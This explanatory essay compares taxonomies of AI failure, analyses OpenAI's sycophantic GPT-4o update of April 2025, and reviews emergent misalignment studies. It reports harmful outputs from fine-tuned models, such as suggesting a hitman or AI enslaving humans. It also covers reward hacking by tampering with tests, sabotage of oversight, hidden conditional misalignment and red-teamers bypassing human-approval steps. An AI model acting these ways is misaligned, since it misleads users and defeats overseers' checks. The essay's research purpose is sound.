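MAST came from logs of agents attempting ordinary tasks, whereas Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, began with security and safety. The team catalogued failures from its own tests, asked other groups in the company to review the list, and interviewed outside developers, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* calls the method a failure mode and effects analysis, a technique engineers use to list the ways a system could go wrong and work out the consequences of each.

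The taxonomy separates security failures, which damage a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which harm users or society. An attacker changing an agent's goal is a security failure, while a system serving some users worse than others is a safety failure. The taxonomy also classes each failure as either novel, meaning that it occurs only in systems with agents, or existing. Existing failures such as hallucination and bias may become more likely or more serious when a model can act.

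Suppose the planner in the train example had stored in its memory the false rule that Friday trains never arrive before noon. A MAST rater would label the resulting errors in the log. A security engineer using Microsoft's taxonomy would also ask whether an attacker had planted the rule and how to control what the agent may store.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the taxonomy's first version as "largely forward-looking", meaning that it included failures the team expected but had not necessarily seen. A year of tests on deployed systems confirmed some predictions and refuted others, and the team then added seven categories, including one for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The testers succeeded most consistently at bypassing the steps where a person is supposed to approve an agent's action. Because they were looking for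 weaknesses, this finding does not show how often this failure occurs in ordinary use.

Microsoft intends its taxonomy for engineers who design agents, security and safety staff who test them before launch, and managers who oversee risk. MAST is more useful to a developer who wants to know what happened in a run that has already failed.

### Thirteen failures compared with human knowledge

In a sociological paper published in *AI and Society* in June 2026, Harry Collins and three co-authors compared how language models and people get their knowledge. They traced 13 kinds of failure to one main cause, the model's sources of information. Three kinds involve reflexivity, roughly the ability to reflect on one's own knowledge. Four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes.

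Each kind comes with an example, which helps readers recognise it but does not show how common it is. The researchers hope that their list is exhaustive and invite additions. The shared cause is also too broad to guide most repairs, because an engineer cannot tell from it whether to change the training text, the instructions or the tools.

Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* lists researchers, policymakers and technology developers as the intended users of the classification. It may suit policymakers best, because they often have to decide when to rely on a fluent answer and seldom have an execution trace to examine.

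In *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, Beyer (2026) argues that schemes designed for developers, such as MAST and Microsoft's taxonomy, may be of little help to people who use chatbots every day. Beyer proposes 22 patterns that a user could recognise and report, such as the gradual loss of instructions given early in a long collaboration. Beyer compiled the list with Claude during more than 660 hours of work that began as legal research, so other users would need to test whether the patterns occur in other kinds of work and with other models.

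## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 under four classifications

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI described the behaviour, the training and the failed checks separately, which makes the incident useful for comparing the medical schemes. Readers can see which of the three each label refers to.

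### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

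The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article, retells a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder. The user asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

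### How the training favoured agreement

In the last stage of training, GPT-4o writes responses to prompts, and a set of reward signals scores each response. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

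An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user wants to put his savings into a weak business idea. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.95. If the main signal carries 90% of the weight, the frank answer wins:

- frank: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86
- flattering: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.635

If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer ranks higher, at 0.775 to 0.70. Only the weights differ between the two cases.

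In its first post, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, it added in a second post that the update had also changed the use of memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Neither post reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

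### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI put the new version through several kinds of check before release:

- Automated tests of behaviour generally gave good results, but none of them tracked sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do with the model.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some said it felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.
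- A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it.

OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that the update had begun to reward. The test could show that users approved of the answers, but not that their approval was a bad guide.

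### Five labels for one update

Jeong classified the update himself in *M-CARE*. The other assignments in the table are inferences from each scheme's descriptions or, for DSA-1, from the names of its disorders.

| Scheme | Label | Who assigned it | What the label names | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Semiology | Extrinsic-pathological phenomenon; possibly Sycophancy-to-Subterfuge Spectrum Disorder | Jeong puts sycophancy in this cell; its use for GPT-4o is inferred | Behaviour | None in particular |
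| M-CARE | Case 016, RLHF Performance Artifact, Level 2 | Jeong | Cause | Change the training |
| DSA-1 | Pathological Sycophancy Disorder | Inferred | Behaviour | None from the name alone |
| DSA-1 | Goal Misalignment Disorder, Proxy Reward Type | Inferred | Cause | Change what training rewards |
| Psychopathia Machinalis | Parasitic Hyperempathy | Inferred | Behaviour, with a presumed cause | Balance the rewards |

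The label "extrinsic-pathological" is easy to justify because users could see the behaviour without access to the network, and OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage sycophancy. The spectrum disorder is a weaker match. Jeong describes it as the only progressive disorder in his list, and GPT-4o would belong near the mild end of the spectrum. OpenAI called the responses "disingenuous", but its account contains no evidence that the model was hiding anything or becoming more deceptive over time.

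*Psychopathia Machinalis* defines Parasitic Hyperempathy as adapting so closely to the user's emotions that perceived comfort takes priority over accuracy or the task. This definition covers much of what ChatGPT's users saw. The paper's example, however, is the "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which expressed exaggerated emotional attachments in 2023. That behavior is different from telling users what they want to hear.

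The same manual lists a bias towards agreeing with users as one cause of Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome, a delusion shared between a chatbot and a user. If the updated model had encouraged a deluded user, a rater could reasonably choose this label instead. The manual rates the systemic risk of Parasitic Hyperempathy as low and that of Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome as high, so the same update could be rated low or high risk depending on the user.

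In DSA-1, the update fits two entries on Medicine for AI's list. Pathological Sycophancy Disorder belongs to the chapter on social interaction, and the proxy-reward type of Goal Misalignment to the chapter on goals. A proxy reward stands in for what the developer wants, as a thumbs-up does for a helpful answer. A rater could give two diagnoses, one for the fault and one for its effect, as with overfitting and irrelevant answers. The severity grade is also uncertain. The distress that OpenAI mentions might count as mild harm (grade 2). The affirmations about hunger could justify grade 4 if possible harm counts, as it did for the false murder accusation.

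### What M-CARE adds, and what it leaves open

Jeong calls the update iatrogenic, meaning harm caused by treatment, because training intended to improve the model made it worse. He also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. On his four axes, the update introduced the fault into the Core (the weights), ChatGPT's ordinary instructions did not cause it, the altered Core conflicted with the expectation of honest help, and the scale of deployment magnified the effects.

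OpenAI found that a user's stored memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. Memory belongs to the Shell in Jeong's scheme, so the Core may not explain every case.

According to Jeong's table of cases, successive rounds of RLHF amplified the sycophancy, whereas OpenAI attributes it to several changes combined in one update. To prevent sycophancy that builds up over many rounds, a developer should track it from one version to the next. If it comes from a combination of changes, testing each change separately will miss it.

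Jeong rates the case at Level 2 based on OpenAI's public statements. It would probably be Level 3 on his earlier three-level scale, because the model was in unrestricted use. That level also requires harm, so an assessor who wanted proof of injury to a particular user might hesitate to assign it.

The labels that name a cause all attribute the failure to the reward signals. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jeong took his account of the cause from OpenAI, and the DSA-1 label fits only if OpenAI's explanation is right.

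### The repair came before the diagnosis

Jeong separates Shell Therapy, such as rewriting instructions, from Core Therapy, such as retraining. He argues that Shell Therapy alone can at best relieve the symptoms of a fault in the Core. OpenAI's response fits this pattern because the new system prompt was a stopgap until engineers could restore the old weights. If the new prompt made the model less sycophantic, that would not show that the old prompt had caused the problem, because a new prompt could also reduce sycophancy that came from the weights.

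The rollback required no diagnosis because it would have undone any fault that the update had introduced, whether in the rewards, the data or the code. Physicians have no equivalent, since they cannot return a patient's body to an earlier state. A correct label mattered more for the next update, when OpenAI had to decide what to change. The company planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is the sort of repair that the cause-based labels suggest.

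Most of the other remedies concerned OpenAI's procedures. The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to expert testers. None of the five labels covers the decision to release the model despite testers' doubts. An engineer who treated the diagnosis as complete would correct the rewards but not the review process.

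### What counts as sycophancy

All four schemes treat sycophancy as one kind of behaviour, but definitions of it differ. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, which is a claim about what drives the behaviour. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* defines sycophancy as excessive alignment with the user's point of view, even when that view is false, unethical or harmful. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common definition, excessive agreement or flattery.

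Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 6, and a chatbot replies that he is brilliant and right. The reply is sycophantic under a definition that counts flattery alone, but not under one that requires agreement with a bad or mistaken view. If another user complains about her manager and the chatbot's reply makes her angrier, OpenAI would count that reply as sycophantic even though it contains no praise or checkable error.

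Vennemeyer and colleagues found that some researchers treat these behaviours as products of one mechanism, while others study them separately. The team tested whether two of the behaviours, agreement and praise, have separate representations inside language models.

### Separating agreement from praise inside a model

The experiment compared three behaviours:

- **Sycophantic agreement:** the model repeats a user's false claim.
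- **Genuine agreement:** the model repeats a user's true claim.
- **Sycophantic praise:** the response contains exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the claim is true.

A model may agree with a false claim because it cannot answer the question correctly, so the researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They built nine datasets from simple arithmetic and from facts such as which country a city is in, and independently varied whether the claim was true and whether praise was present. They worded the praise in many ways so that they would not mistake a reaction to one word for a reaction to flattery.

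They recorded the model's activations for each example and calculated a direction for each behaviour:

direction = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it

For example, if the averages were (3, 1) with praise and (1, 1) without it, the direction for praise would be (2, 0). To test a direction, the researchers measured how far each example's activations extended along it. They summarised the results as an AUROC, the chance that a random example of the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

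In Qwen3-30B, an open model, layers 5 to 15 separated the two kinds of agreement only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.8, while layers 20 to 30 separated them with an AUROC above 0.97. Praise was distinguishable by layer 8. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Between the directions for the two kinds of agreement, it fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, from three families, showed the same pattern.

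Two behaviours can have different directions and still depend on each other, so the researchers also added a multiple of one direction to the activations and counted how often each behaviour appeared in the output. Strengthening sycophantic agreement made the model accept more false claims but hardly changed how often it accepted true ones or praised the user. Strengthening praise had little effect on agreement. Tests on two smaller models gave similar results, with some effect on the other behaviours but much less than on the intended one.

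### Two mechanisms or two ingredients

The evidence for separating praise from agreement is good. It is less clear that sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate mechanisms, because a simpler account predicts the same results. Suppose the model represents only whether an answer agrees with the user (+1 or −1) and whether it is true (+1 or −1). Sycophantic agreement is then (1, −1) and genuine agreement (1, 1). With equal numbers of all four combinations, subtracting the average of the other three from each gives these directions:

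- sycophantic agreement: (4/3, −4/3)
- genuine agreement: (4/3, 4/3)

These two directions are at right angles, close to what the researchers measured at layer 25. If the early layers do not yet represent truth, both directions reduce to the same vector, (4/3, 0), which matches the measurements there too. The interventions also fit, because a push towards "agree" and "false" makes the model accept a wrong claim, but the two parts cancel out when the claim is right. One agreement signal combined with one truth signal could therefore produce the whole pattern. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

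Another limit is that the models almost never agreed with false claims until the researchers intervened, because the experiment used only questions the models could answer. The experiment shows that the behaviours can occur separately, but not how often they do so in a model that is sycophantic without intervention, such as the updated GPT-4o.

### Conversations without a right answer

Much of the GPT-4o update's bad behaviour in April 2025 could not be checked against a correct answer. Researchers use the term "social sycophancy" for behaviour that protects or flatters users' views of themselves, including in conversations about feelings and relationships. Vennemeyer and colleagues list emotional validation, acceptance of the user's framing and mimicry as other forms of sycophancy, but left them out to avoid complicating the experiment. Their main results therefore do not cover a chatbot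 that fuels anger or validates doubts.

They did check their findings on SYCON-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that uses a different definition. Its conversations have several turns, and the pressure on the model builds up implicitly instead of coming from one stated claim. They report that the behaviours remained separable both there and on SycophancyEval, an older benchmark with stated claims but harder prompts.

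Newer behavioural studies also support dividing sycophancy into types. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2026), who distinguished agreement sycophancy from perspective sycophancy, in which a model adopts the user's viewpoint, and found that the two behave differently in long conversations. A 2026 review by Ye and colleagues found that researchers had already split sycophancy into many constructs, often with conflicting definitions. Two sycophancy benchmarks may therefore give conflicting results for the same model, as the tests of gender bias did.

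Results can also vary within one subject. Jeong cites SycoEval-EM, a 2026 medical test in which models differed greatly in their resistance to sycophancy and only a small minority resisted it consistently across clinical situations.

### When to split the category

Robins and Guze's validators suggest that separate diagnoses would be justified if some models flattered users heavily but corrected their mistakes, while others did the reverse. A difference in response to treatment would also support separate diagnoses, for instance if training a model to reject false claims left its flattery unchanged. The interventions in Vennemeyer's experiment suggest that this could happen, but they added a direction to the model's activations rather than retraining it.

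A shared cause would be a reason to keep praise, false agreement and emotional validation in one category. To test for one, developers could train two copies of a model, one with the thumbs ratings and one without, and measure all three behaviours in each. If all three rose together in the copy trained on the ratings, a single label would help engineers find the right fix, even if the model represented the behaviours separately.

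Jeong extends this reasoning by putting sycophancy in the same category as an agent's failure to ask questions. This wide category is compatible with Vennemeyer's narrow ones because Jeong classifies behaviours by how they arise in training and Vennemeyer by how a trained model represents them.

A broad label can also be useful before anyone knows the cause, like the provisional diagnoses planned for the next DSM. A user could report a fawning chatbot as sycophantic without choosing a subtype. But tests before release need the subtypes, because a developer who had checked only whether the April update agreed with incorrect sums might have approved it while it was encouraging people to act on their anger.

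## Emergent misalignment: several symptoms with one known cause

Emergent misalignment is probably the closest AI research has come to a discovery like the one that linked general paresis to a single bacterium. Researchers fine-tune a model to do one narrow task badly, such as writing insecure code, and it then gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They know the fine-tuning is the cause because they did it themselves. Other teams have looked for a sign of the problem inside the model and tried treatments, so most of Robins and Guze's validators can be applied to emergent misalignment.

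### Six thousand insecure programs

A team led by Jan Betley first reported the effect in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reviews and extends that work. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer contained only code with a security flaw, and no comment pointed the flaw out. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks.

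The researchers then asked the model eight open questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user said she had "had enough" of her husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. An unmodified GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and for coherence, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers.

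| Model | Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
| Weaker recent models | Insecure code | Almost none |
| Control | Secure code | No similar effect |
| Control | Insecure code that the user had asked for | No similar effect |
| Control | Compliance with harmful requests | No similar effect |

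The figures for the weaker models depend on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked for answers written as Python code, some models that had seemed unaffected also gave misaligned answers.

### The same code for a harmless purpose

In the second control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The broad misalignment did not appear, so flawed code alone cannot be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. Supplying flawed code is ordinary help when the user wants it for a lesson, but a betrayal when the user expects it to be safe.

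A later experiment found a similar contrast without fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight pieces of bad advice in a model's prompt and asked it about other things. When the advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, 32% of scored replies were misaligned after bad financial advice and 34% after bad sports advice. When the same text appeared as documents, both figures were about 1%.

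The evidence for this cause is stronger than the evidence for the causes of most psychiatric diagnoses. Researchers can train one copy of a model on the harmful dataset and an identical copy on a harmless one. Psychiatrists who suspect that childhood abuse contributes to depression cannot run such an experiment, so they have to compare people who also differ in many other ways.

Insecure code is one of several kinds of training data that cause emergent misalignment. Bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports have the same kind of effect, and so do some number sequences. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences. They then removed the instruction and trained another copy of GPT-4o on the numbers, which often included ones with bad associations, such as 666. The trained copy gave misaligned answers, mostly when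 the questions had the same format as the training data. Training on numbers that GPT-4o produced without the instruction had almost no effect.

### Do the symptoms form a consistent picture?

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 13 datasets. They tested every resulting model for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hallucination, with 3,202 test items in all. They excluded items on the subject of the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice is expected to give more of it. For each behaviour they calculated:

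shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived on 20% of items before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B may have shifted so little because the training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Copies of the models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed.

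Fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley's eight questions often had different symptoms. In 68% of 1,317 such pairs, the shifts for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, most often for deception. The insecure-code dataset, which had produced the original symptom, led to a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions, averaged over the eight models, but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Betley and colleagues had not used any of these models.

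A diagnosis can cover varied symptoms, as major depression does, but the DSM sets a threshold for diagnosing depression. Emergent misalignment has no agreed threshold for how many behaviours must change, or by how much.

Measurement adds to the uncertainty. In a position paper, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judge models and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also note that many studies tell the judge that the researcher is worried the model "might be harmful", which could influence the scores. Domingues and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the position paper, averaged two judges' scores, but only one person checked the judges' work.

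### A toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a sign of this misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into about 2.1 million patterns. They then selected the 1,000 that had increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and strengthened each one in the original model to see its effect.

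The pattern with the strongest effect is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. The researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. Its increase also distinguished all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones across the subjects the researchers examined.

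In their explanation, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because that character makes those answers more likely. This also strengthens the character's other habits. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that the team had rewarded for wrong answers.

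Changing the pattern changed the behaviour, so the pattern helps cause it. But the cause is less simple than a single bacterium causing a disease, because nine other patterns also had strong effects, several of them linked to sarcasm. Different datasets activated different mixtures of these patterns and led to different behaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

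### A simpler explanation

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from training data. They recorded a model's activations before fine-tuning and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts produced the most harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because the researchers averaged the prompts in small groups and reported the layer that gave the best result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

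The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

Li and colleagues then tested whether training on different datasets produces the same internal changes. The directions associated with misalignment were similar for medical and financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction taken from the version trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

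They also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. The instructed models were harmful whether or not a prompt resembled the training data, which the researchers take as evidence against the persona explanation. The result is evidence against a complete change of character, but a character learned in training could still emerge more strongly when a prompt resembles that training. Their tests also used different models and a different kind of internal direction from Wang's, so the toxic persona may still be a valid sign in GPT-4o.

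*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that even where the directions match, it is not yet known whether the same network components cause the behaviour.

### Where the condition ends

Emergent misalignment separates well from jailbreaking on Robins and Guze's test of delimitation, because each can occur without the other. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to accept such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

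Damage to a model's general ability is harder to rule out, since fine-tuning can make a model worse at everything. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points on tests of ability, so damage cannot explain most of the shifts. But Ministral, the most affected model, lost nearly seven points.

The boundary between emergent misalignment and the effects of harmless but unusual training data is blurred. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in art and music, and another on answers about bodily waste. About 6% of the first model's coherent answers were misaligned, and about 5% of the second's. So a similar rate after training on harmful advice would be weak evidence that the harmful content was responsible. The results also suggest a gradual transition, rather than the gap Kendell and Jablensky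 would have looked for.

Reward hacking raises the opposite question, whether two seemingly separate failures are really one. In reinforcement learning, a model may earn the reward without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat in the company's own training environments also misbehaved more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the effect in a simple open-source environment, with four or five training runs per condition.

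Wang and colleagues found narrower misalignment in their reward-hacking model. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight than before, and its toxic persona pattern was more active. A diagnosis based on that pattern would group this model with the insecure-code models, even though it would pass as healthy on the usual questions.

### How the condition develops

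A finished model's weights do not change by themselves, so emergent misalignment does not get better or worse on its own once training stops. Researchers can follow it during training by testing saved copies of the model, as Betley and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. Copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code began to score differently on the misalignment tests after about 40 training steps. Their coding had diverged earlier and continued to change, so the researchers do not expect stopping training early to prevent the problem.

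The condition may also have a silent stage. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of good and bad data. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona pattern was more active, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when bad data made up 25% of a health dataset, or 75% of a code dataset. This gives some support to Jeong's idea that an internal scan could detect a latent condition before any symptoms appear. But each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment does not show one model passing from the silent stage to the visible one.

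### How much training restores normal behaviour

Emergent misalignment seemed easy to reverse at first. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, the share of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but both are far fewer than the original 6,000. Further training on correct health advice instead of secure programs reduced the share to 0.5%.

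On a broader set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good data apparently reduced the wider symptoms without completely correcting the original fault.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason for caution about rapid recoveries. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. The model recovered after about 40 good examples and then seemed immune to further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They also failed to reproduce an internal change that an earlier study had linked to the onset of misalignment.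 They used one model and mainly one dataset, so their results do not overturn Wang's, but it would be worth checking the effect of answer length in Wang's study too.

An apparent fix may also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide the misalignment until something in the context triggers it. In Domingues and colleagues' summary, such a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves in certain contexts. A developer who repeated only the eight original questions would wrongly conclude that the intervention had worked.

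Attempts to prevent emergent misalignment test its cause more specifically. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this setting. *Shallow Beliefs* found that this reduced the wider misbehaviour caused by reward hacking, much as giving a harmless purpose for insecure code had reduced the misbehaviour caused by training on it. Both results fit the theory that apparent intent matters. But when the researchers tried to inoculate a model by fine-tuning it on artificial documents, the misbehaviour still spread, even though tests suggested that the model had learned what the documents were meant to teach.

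A model's recovery after training on good data is weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because such training might reverse many recent changes, whatever their cause.

### A disease of the laboratory

Emergent misalignment has known causes, but researchers have few natural cases to study. Betley and colleagues note that most of the datasets used to study it are at least partly synthetic, and they leave open how often ordinary data would have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues trained models on incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the models also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

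Anthropic's reward-hacking result is closer to practice, because models can learn to cheat during normal training without anyone supplying bad answers. But the researchers still knew what to look for. A harder test would start with a deployed model that misbehaves in several unrelated ways. Investigators who did not know its history would use the internal sign to predict whether its training had included a narrow fault, then check their prediction against the developer's records.
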